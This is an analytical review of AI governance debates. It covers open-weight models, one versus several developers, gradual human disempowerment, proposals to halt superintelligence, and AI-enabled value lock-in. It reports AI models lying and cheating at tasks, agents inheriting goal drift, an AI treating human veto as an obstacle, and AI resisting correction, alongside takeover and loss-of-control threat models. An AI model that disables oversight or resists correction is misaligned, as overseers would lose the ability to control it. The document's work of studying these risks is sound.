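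In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) restated the idea as decentralized, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. The essay included two safety measures for AI, summarised in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). One would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. The other is a worldwide "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90% to 99%.

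Buterin wants an emergency brake on the whole world's computers, even though he is a prominent advocate of decentralization. The One Ring argument would apply to whoever controlled that brake, unless they had to share control. Buterin also has a financial interest in decentralized technology. Ethereum, which he created, had a market value of about $450 billion when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, and the 2025 essay proposes uses for cryptocurrency within d/acc.

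### Room for moral disagreement

The fourth argument is that the owners of a single AI project, even if honest and careful, might be wrong about what is good. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that central control could permanently embed values that large parts of the world's population oppose, and that large institutions tend to drift from their purpose and stifle new ideas. Someone who thinks some values are better than others can still accept this argument if they also think that people discover moral mistakes partly by seeing others live differently, which they could not do if every society had to use AI with the same values.

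Some groups already build AI that no large company would have made for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that develops speech models for te reo Māori. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Mozilla also signed the July letter.

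Neither project needed the most capable AI. A government could restrict the publication of the strongest models and still let communities build their own smaller ones. This would protect much of the diversity people value today, but less of it if the strongest models came to make the important decisions, because the smaller ones would then differ only on matters those decisions left open.

### What each argument requires

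| Argument | Several strong developers | Wide access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed power is harder to abuse | Essential | Not enough, because an owner can withdraw it | A fallback if every owner refuses service |
| Outsiders find faults | Helpful, because rivals want to expose them | Essential | Useful for studying a model's internals, if its developer won't let researchers in |
| Defenders need good tools | Helpful if one provider refuses to serve them | Essential | Necessary where defenders cannot depend on a provider |
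| People can follow different values | Helpful, but one developer could permit many variants | Essential, with freedom to adapt the model | The only guarantee that the developer cannot later forbid a variant |

Of the four arguments, only the one about abuse strictly depends on having several developers of comparable strength, since a thousand weak developers could not restrain a dominant one. Five competing companies that each gave researchers and defenders generous access to hosted models would provide most of the benefits cited in the other three arguments.

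The case for open weights therefore rests mainly on distrust of companies and governments. People who expect companies to keep their promises, or governments to enforce them, can settle for a hosted model, but others will want a copy that nobody can take away. If all five companies answer to one government, that government could order every hosted service to refuse the same customers.

Commercial interests matter most here because the signatories of the July letter recommend open weights where narrower access would often be enough. *AI is Oil, Not God* explains what they stand to gain. Companies profit when the things people use alongside their products become cheap, and open-weight models are cheap. Those models run on Nvidia's chips and Dell's computers, and the security company CrowdStrike benefits if defenders have the same AI as attackers.

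Companies with closed models have interests too. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suspects that their warnings about superintelligence are a way to escape competition from one another and from China. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow.

### What cannot be undone

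Nvidia and the other signatories concede in their letter that a published model cannot be recalled, and they add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, so uncertainty about the danger is a reason to wait.

Supporters of spreading AI widely can answer that concentration may also be irreversible. If only one company has a capability, it can use the delay before others get it to extend its lead, and by next year it may be too strong for anyone to make it share. But a developer loses control of its weights on the day it publishes them, whereas a dominant company would probably need longer to entrench itself, and a government might still be able to intervene.

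Publishing one model also does not commit anyone to publishing the next. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author is neutral about open models, notes that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If open models became dangerous while the closed ones were aligned, people would have about six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed systems. That is little time to pass a law, and a warning would be of limited use unless someone had the authority to stop the next release. Buterin's soft pause would make the spread of models partly reversible, since people who hold a model still need computers to run it, but it would require central control over hardware.

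Naam says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. This narrow condition leaves out a model that would never act alone but could show thousands of people how to make a pathogen, the kind of danger that worries Bostrom most. On misuse, Naam replies that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed remedies themselves risk totalitarianism.

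Evidence from an open-weight model already on thousands of computers could change Naam's mind, but it would come too late for anyone to withdraw the model. To be useful, the evidence would have to come from tests on the closed models that are a few months ahead, and the companies that own them would have to publish the results.

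## Views that reject the choice between one developer and many

Some researchers think the number of AI developers matters less than either side of the debate assumes. One view is that a well-run version of either arrangement, one developer or many, would be far better than a badly run version of the other. Another is that people will lose influence to AI whether one company builds it or many do. A third is that nobody, alone or in competition, can yet build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) without an unacceptable risk of killing everyone.

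### One western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar compare a single western project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. A merger would end the race between western companies, but the benefit might be smaller than it looks because teams inside one project can race each other. Rivalry also has some benefits. Companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and they build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

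The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computers should speed up a merged project, and going faster could mean less racing later, because a country two years ahead can pause for one and still be ahead. Davidson and Hadshar think the most valuable time to pause would be between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially useful. But China might merge its own projects in response, and do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause just as it was winning.

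Replacing several AI companies with a single project would, in most ways, concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It could also keep its best systems for itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them soon and cheaply or lose business. The project would grow closer to the government too, because the president can work more closely with one project than with five. Several partly independent centres of power would then become something like one.

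The law could limit a merged project, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such limits would last. Competing companies sell access because they need the money, but a monopoly would do so only because a rule required it. The two researchers have seen no convincing account of what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring the rule.

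It is less clear whether a merger would improve information security. The government would probably give a merged project its best defences, but the project would also be a bigger and more tempting target, and might attract attacks before those defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar suspect that a merger would do more to stop weak thieves than strong ones. It might prevent theft by criminals but not by China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive.

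They conclude that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, and that anyone confident it would be good is mistaken. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but this depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates, and say they could be wrong if an AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons turned out to be the larger risk.

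They advise improving whichever arrangement arises, because they think the gap between good and bad versions of either one matters much more than the gap between one project and several. Stronger information security would help in both cases, as would ways to prevent anyone from building AI that is secretly loyal to them. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, and leave the rest to private companies. If there are several projects, they could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

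That is sensible, but it is less of a hedge than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar point out that both good versions depend on a competent American government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies. If the government does its job badly, the number of projects matters again, because several badly regulated companies can at least expose and compete with one another.

### What has changed since 2024

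Davidson and Hadshar argued that rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, since a market can support two projects if revenue is more than double the cost of training. Events have supported their view that several projects can survive. Three American companies were still competing closely in late 2026, though ownership of the hardware had become more concentrated. Events have given less support to the hope that somebody would govern those projects well.

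Competition has been a weaker guarantee of access than they expected. For example, the Google model that led the rankings in late October was open only to selected users. Separate companies also may not be very independent of the government. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, both told the US government first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a "tech-industrial complex" of AI companies, their financiers and government agencies, including defence. Five companies inside such a complex are not five separate centres of power, though they are still harder to control than one.

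The race with China also looks different now. Jedlička notes that the Chinese state already devotes vast resources to AI research, partly for military ends, so an American merger might provoke less extra effort than Davidson and Hadshar feared. The American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months, at least among public models, and a country with that lead could not pause for a year and stay ahead. Pooling computers to lengthen the lead would therefore be more valuable than before, if it worked. Stealing weights would bring less benefit, because a thief who took a company's best public model would be only three months ahead of someone who had downloaded the best open-weight model for free.

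The case against a merger also assumes that regulation will calm the race between companies and that several projects can be secure. Hassabis and Altman were still calling for new oversight bodies in the second half of 2026, which suggests that neither yet felt much restraint. On security, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect companies to build advanced AI before they can protect it from states, and America's adversaries to steal it. They accept that the government might require better security and help to provide it, as Davidson and Hadshar are counting on it to do.

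### Losing influence without a takeover

All of this assumes that some people, few or many, will control the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its civilization even if AI improves slowly, no AI system plots against its makers and nobody seizes power.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. A government that starves its farmers and soldiers will eventually have no food and no army. People easily overlook this second protection because every society has always had it.

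In the economy, AI would replace workers and then managers, because companies that kept people in those jobs would fall behind companies that didn't. People would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies produce.

In culture, AI would create more and more of what people read and watch, and might become their friend or partner. Until now, ideas that left whole communities unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with those communities. AI could keep producing and spreading such ideas no matter how badly the people who believed them were doing.

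States listen to citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes. If most revenue came from taxes on AI profits, a government would have little reason to represent its citizens. Politicians might still pass the laws, but on the advice of AI systems that had also drafted them. AI would also give the state new ways to influence what people think and do, which could make it harder for them to organise protests.

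Kulveit and colleagues expect a failing part of society to weaken the healthy parts that might otherwise rescue it, for instance by using the state to protect jobs. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. Job protections would then weaken, and companies would replace more people and have still more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. They think the process could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

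The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful actors. In the story, companies buy software to manage their staff, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that these companies no longer serve humanity, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up something that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water or oxygen.

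Critch then changes the details and reaches the same ending each time. In one variant, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, governments demand detailed reports, and countries with looser rules attract the business until stricter countries relax theirs. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues if a participant drops out and does not depend on who takes which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Likewise, shutting down or aligning a single AI company may achieve little if others take its place, whereas reducing the competitive pressure on all of them might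 work.

Having a single developer might not remove the pressure to automate. The developer would have no competitors to keep up with, but it might sell the same AI to thousands of companies that compete with each other, and they would still be under that pressure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI could leave people in the same position even without competition. An AI with the task of protecting human welfare might still treat people's ability to overrule it as an obstacle. If it made their veto ineffective, people would be powerless but still comfortable, so welfare as the AI measured it might hardly fall.

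### Would people really lose control?

Critics of the production web asked why a company that truly served its shareholders would keep producing until they died. Critch answered that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each AI would be doing what its board asked, but the boards might fail to agree to slow down together, even if they all wanted to.

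Davidson is not convinced that this would disempower everybody. In rough notes titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says some would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them. Owners' spending would still decide which culture sells. If alignment is solved, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose power, and they are few enough to agree on a change of course.

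Davidson therefore thinks the convincing versions of the scenario involve either misaligned AI or a small elite with power over everyone else. He guesses that an outcome where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He grants that an elite could gain power through markets without setting out to seize it, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether the elite would lose power too. If he is right, AI development that began with many competing companies could end in concentrated power without a coup.

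His reassurance is also strongest when there are few developers, because a few dozen leaders may be able to make a deal that several hundred companies could not. In the most plausible version of the scenario Davidson could construct, about 20 leading AI companies compete, several rival blocs of countries have their own AI, and hundreds of firms adapt the models for customers. Many of those customers prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them.

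Owning property may protect people less than Davidson assumes. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and someone without a wage has no other means of support if the state stops. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. However, British kings lost that power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control.

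According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI adviser that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. Tests before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm without showing how much the user will trust the adviser after a thousand answers. A leader who no longer checks the advice cannot know whether it is truthful.

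Jedlička objects instead that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back. Jedlička expects serious conflict even before very advanced AI arrives, because people will act in anticipation of it, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Such conflict makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, but it could either speed up or reverse the loss of power. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think economic and cultural pressure would weaken it. Who is right may depend on timing, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. People would have to resist before AI could do most of their jobs.

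The same problem affects political remedies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a new kind of human-owned company for AI agents. It responds to the worry about disempowerment by suggesting redistribution to people who lose their jobs or to everybody. It also notes that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or allow AI companies to grow only as they proved trustworthy. These remedies depend on voters controlling the state, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that control.

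People can delegate work to AI without losing power for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. These ways include the right to make the decisions, the ability to replace an AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This suggests watching for the loss of these options. A ministry that lets AI draft its letters has lost very little, but if it has also dismissed its experienced staff and cannot change suppliers, it may be unable to take the work back.

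Davidson would leave most work on the problem until later, since a gradual process gives people time to study it and AI to help them respond. He also doubts that the scenario's mildly misaligned AI would stay that way for years, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. They would either improve it or be misaligned enough to pose the usual danger of a takeover. Waiting is reasonable if the early stages are reversible, but riskier if people first lose the skills and bargaining power they would need later.

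### Halting because neither arrangement is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has a team that works on AI governance, and several of its members would stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Barnett and Scher, who belong to it, rated four possible futures on four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
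|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| One American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Competing companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The national project scores lower on misuse and the competing companies score lower on lock-in, which is the usual trade-off. But both score high on loss of control, which Barnett and Scher consider the default result of building superintelligence soon. If nobody knows how to align such a system, even a careful monopoly would lose control of it, as hurried competitors would.

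*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect alignment to fail. An AI's goals emerge from training instead of being written line by line by developers, and nobody can reliably inspect them or adjust them by hand. Companies have also failed to solve much easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models still lie and cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts.

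Scher and colleagues think governments should refuse to run even a 10% risk of extinction, so their argument does not require catastrophe to be certain. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Much of Scher and colleagues' disagreement with Davidson and Hadshar is about how large the risk from misalignment is. It makes sense to worry about who controls the AI if that risk is a few percent, but the question can wait if it is 50%.

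Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt that lasts decades. A short pause would be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself, but they argue that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

### The power needed to enforce a halt

A halt would have to be global. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Public rankings from late 2026 suggest it would now take less time. If only the United States and China stopped, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts research into more capable AI.

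They dislike restricting research but think a halt would fail unless research is restricted. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. Their agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave runs below 10²² unmonitored. If research continued at that pace, an AI that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without being detected. As the computing needed kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

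An authority able to track chips, monitor training and question researchers could abuse those powers. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its governing council, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to be able to change the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Supporters of a single AI project make much the same argument for giving control to a few people.

Scher and colleagues admit that the plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course creates far more. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they expect perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would keep anyone from gaining that power while governments prepared for it. To limit abuse, they propose sharing control among countries, defining inspectors' powers narrowly and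 requiring transparency. They note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and control exports of sensitive technology.

The reply is persuasive if superintelligence would give its owners unrivalled power. Davidson and Hadshar think rules could prevent that, for example by making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models. Barnett and Scher's ratings also give the reply only limited support, because they rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium both for a halt and for lightly regulated competition. They still prefer the halt, partly because they do not believe light regulation can last. They expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to national security, perhaps with a national project, which they rate as a high risk for lock-in. The case for a halt as a protection against tyranny therefore depends on a forecast of what governments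 would otherwise do.

A halt is also becoming harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the work of AI research. They warn that after that point, governments would need more invasive controls, covering how people use existing systems as well as how they train new ones. By December 2026, Altman was already discussing how to limit AI that improves itself.

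Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Barnett and Scher would start with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments decide to. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction could support this as a precaution. But the off switch would need much of the same monitoring as the agreement, so it carries some of the same danger of abuse.

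A halt would also leave open how many developers there should be. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is not a complete strategy, and Scher and colleagues suggest, as one condition for lifting it, the creation of a globally monitored AI project, which someone would have to run. During the halt, people would go on using existing AI, and companies could go on replacing workers with it.

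## Whether a dominant power could fix its values permanently

Every government so far has eventually fallen or changed, including those whose founders meant them to last forever. If that remains true, concentrated AI power could produce a terrible regime, but people would one day have a chance to repair the damage. If AI could keep a regime going for millions of years, that chance might never come. It would then be worth tolerating much more misuse and more accidents to stop anyone from gaining so much power.

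The most detailed argument that AI could fix values permanently is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). It assumes that AGI exists and argues that people could then store a detailed record of almost any set of values without losing information. They could also build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the leading economic and military powers jointly created such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the paper argues, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

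Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its own founders could never change. They think the arguments about storing values and resisting disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, because they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might shift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which a society could probably achieve if it was willing to give up economic growth and new technology.

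### Why earlier regimes ended

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four reasons past states changed. AI could remove some of these reasons much more easily than others.

| Source of change | Example | What AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | Little, unless one power dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | AI systems need not die, and AI might help medicine stop people ageing |
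| New technology that favours other values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Give one power such a large lead that no invention could overturn it |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or decline to stop it | Replace the soldiers, police and officials who might change sides |

Revolts would change the most. If loyal AI systems did all the essential jobs, soldiers and workers could no longer bring down a regime by refusing to serve it. Its opponents would have to attack it, and the regime could use AI to watch for attacks. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. If that price fell a hundredfold, which is within the range of price drops in past decades, using AI to watch every citizen full-time would cost less than $900 per citizen per year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime would need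 to watch people that closely.

The evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of rulers keep a regime's values from becoming permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power before they die of old age, so a ruler who did not age but still depended on human generals might not last much longer than one who did.

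AI does least to remove foreign pressure, which can work without an invasion. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A regime could escape such influences only if it had no outsiders to fear or envy. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a world government is feasible if enough of the world wants one, but in much of its case for extreme stability, it assumes that some institution already has uncontested economic and military power.

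### Storing values and acting on them

The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about moral dilemmas raised by new technology. A regime's founders could leave behind a stored mind to answer such questions, such as a computer emulation of a particular person's brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning how the founders would decide hard cases. They could use it to preserve anything from reverence for a religion to a rule that all major decisions must be democratic.

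Computers can protect such a record through *error correction*. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. The chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. This protection increases a calculation of *w* steps to only about *w* log *w* steps. Both uses assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the copies also have to be far apart.

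A person or an AI must then act on the stored values. Nobody can yet reliably align advanced AI, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and the founders might accept AI whose values were close to their own, since human successors would not match them exactly either. A dominant power could also ban competing AI systems and take as long as it liked to examine its own. But a developer still competing for dominance would not have time for slow methods, and might end up with AI that served nobody's intentions.

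Even a well-aligned AI might change. It would have to keep learning about the world, and if its values were bound up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning might alter them. Error correction would not help, because the computer would be processing its data correctly. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several remedies:

- The institution could frequently reset AI systems to an earlier version that it had thoroughly tested.
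- For important decisions, it could start up fresh copies of the original AI and give each one the evidence in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, something would be wrong.
- AI systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- If a particular argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could prevent them from encountering it.

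The last of these could go as far as banning whole areas of philosophy, or all technological progress. A regime could therefore block the serious thought that would otherwise lead it to abandon its values. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI systems can suffer, some of this testing and resetting might be a moral catastrophe.

Natural disasters would seldom threaten such an institution. Asteroids and volcanoes become global catastrophes mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, and an AI civilization could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. To protect itself from people, the institution would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about attacks by people, since one hack might spread everywhere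 in a highly centralized world but not in a more divided one.

### How reliable the institution would have to be

An institution with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has even odds of lasting only 69 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of failing must be about 7 in 10 million, because 0.9999993 to the power of a million is about one half.

Humanity may not meet that standard. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilization would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). An AI institution would have to be hardier than people, which is plausible because it wouldn't need crops or protection from disease.

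Random drift is fairly easy to control. Suppose three copies of an AI vote on a decision, and each has a 1% chance of having drifted. In the worst case, the copies that have drifted all prefer the same wrong answer, so the vote fails if at least two have drifted. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. But the vote does nothing against drift that all the copies share:

| Source of each copy's 1% risk | One copy | Three copies vote | Five copies vote |
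|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy drifts independently | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Half the risk is common to all copies | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All the risk is common | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the copies drifted independently, the institution could bring the yearly risk below 7 in 10 million by using seven copies and resetting them every year. But if there were also a one-in-a-million chance each year that all the copies drifted together, no number of copies would bring the risk that low. This could happen if they shared a flaw from training or were all persuaded by the same argument, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong thing.

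Experiments on existing AI agents have found that one system's drift from its goal can pass to another. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages and news urged them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models kept to theirs almost perfectly for 30 rounds. The newer models then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, along with a record of its actions. Two previously steady models, Qwen3-235B and a standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, copied the drift and usually made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

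In a harder test, the models had to minimize emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to maximizing profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Several others identified the right goal and bought profitable stocks with new money, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held.

A few dozen rounds of simulated trading are weak evidence about how an AI would behave over a million years, and developers have released much stronger models since. Still, the experiment is relevant to the proposed remedies. A fresh copy with no record to read would have avoided this drift, which supports frequent resets. But a supervisor that had to read the record to check it might start to drift too. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that resist drift may resist correction. The AI that held most firmly to a good constitution would be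 just as hard to correct if the constitution were bad.

### Obedient AI, or AI with goals of its own

A small group of people could lock in their values using AI that obeyed them. They would need to solve the alignment problem, at least in its easier form, and have enough AI and weapons to overpower everyone else. They would also have to stay united. If their AI only followed orders, they could still change their minds and give it new ones. They could rule that out by having the AI enforce a fixed constitution, even against themselves.

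An AI with goals of its own could cause lock-in even if nobody wanted it, because its developers might have failed to align it. But it would have to take power from people who opposed it, and then make sure that its copies and successors shared its goals, which is an alignment problem too. Finnveden and colleagues do not examine whether a world under misaligned AI would be stable. Much of their case for stability relies on careful design and testing, which an AI with accidental goals might not have had. Such an AI's values could keep changing forever, and people might still never regain control.

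Progress on alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives a would-be dictator a workforce that never disobeys. A regime that relied on AI it could not align would probably lose power to that AI.

### How lock-in could begin this century

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that events within the lifetimes of people alive today could affect how good the future is for as long as civilization lasts, and that this is reasonably likely.

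In MacAskill's main example, a dominant country, company or alliance writes a constitution, aligns an AGI to enforce it, and puts copies of the AGI in many places. All military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. If a question arises about what the constitution means, officials can restart the original AGI and ask it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

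Other technologies could have a similar effect. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with himself. People may also be able to choose what their descendants believe, or to edit their own minds so that they can never doubt their religion or party. A dictator who designed the population would not need to spy on it, because nobody would want to rebel. MacAskill worries that even without a dictator, each generation would build its moral mistakes into the next, and that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without those mistakes.

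The usual sources of upheaval could also disappear. A civilization that had discovered every important technology would no longer be surprised by new inventions, and highly capable AI would help its leaders avoid serious mistakes. Its leaders would also face less outside pressure if one power ruled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

A regime would not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If each period were twice as long as the one before, it would take 17 periods to pass a million years. The regime would have even odds of lasting that long if its chance of losing power were 4% in each period. That is about 0.4% a year in the first ten years, which some ordinary governments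 may already achieve. In the last period, of 655,360 years, it is about 6 in 100 million a year. The standard is as strict in the end, but the rulers have a very long time to reach it. If they are likely to keep reducing the risk quickly enough, the decisive moment could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The estimate is his own judgement, not the result of a model. For example, if the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today, the variance would fall by a third if this century's events shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. That would be a very large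 effect for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

The evidence that powerful people would want to lock in their values is better than the evidence that they could. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. MacAskill adds that people can want to keep power without having bad motives. For example, people who sincerely believe in democracy might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of fascism.

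### Whether anyone could dominate so completely

The economist Robin Hanson rejects much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software never dies, but it becomes less useful as the world changes. Bacteria, which biologists long thought were individually immortal, still compete fiercely. Hanson also doubts that one AI system could improve quickly enough to overpower everyone else, the only scenario of MacAskill's that he thinks comes close to explaining permanent domination.

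The points about cities and software show that preserving an institution or its code is not enough to preserve its values. *AGI and Lock-in* largely accepts this, so it discusses resets, supervisors and tests at length. A city, by contrast, cannot bring back its founders every year to check whether its council still shares their views. Hanson's doubts about domination are more damaging, because the paper assumes domination without showing how anyone would achieve it.

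The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) found the same weakness in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. He points out that the claim about lasting millions of years begins with most of the great powers agreeing to create a single institution. He thinks it utopian to expect something so close to world peace while climate change puts those powers under strain.

Lock-in could also happen without agreement. MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development so much that a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than all the others. How much the lock-in argument matters depends largely on how likely a small group is to become that dominant, because a regime with strong rivals has to keep changing to compete with them, however perfectly it has stored its values.

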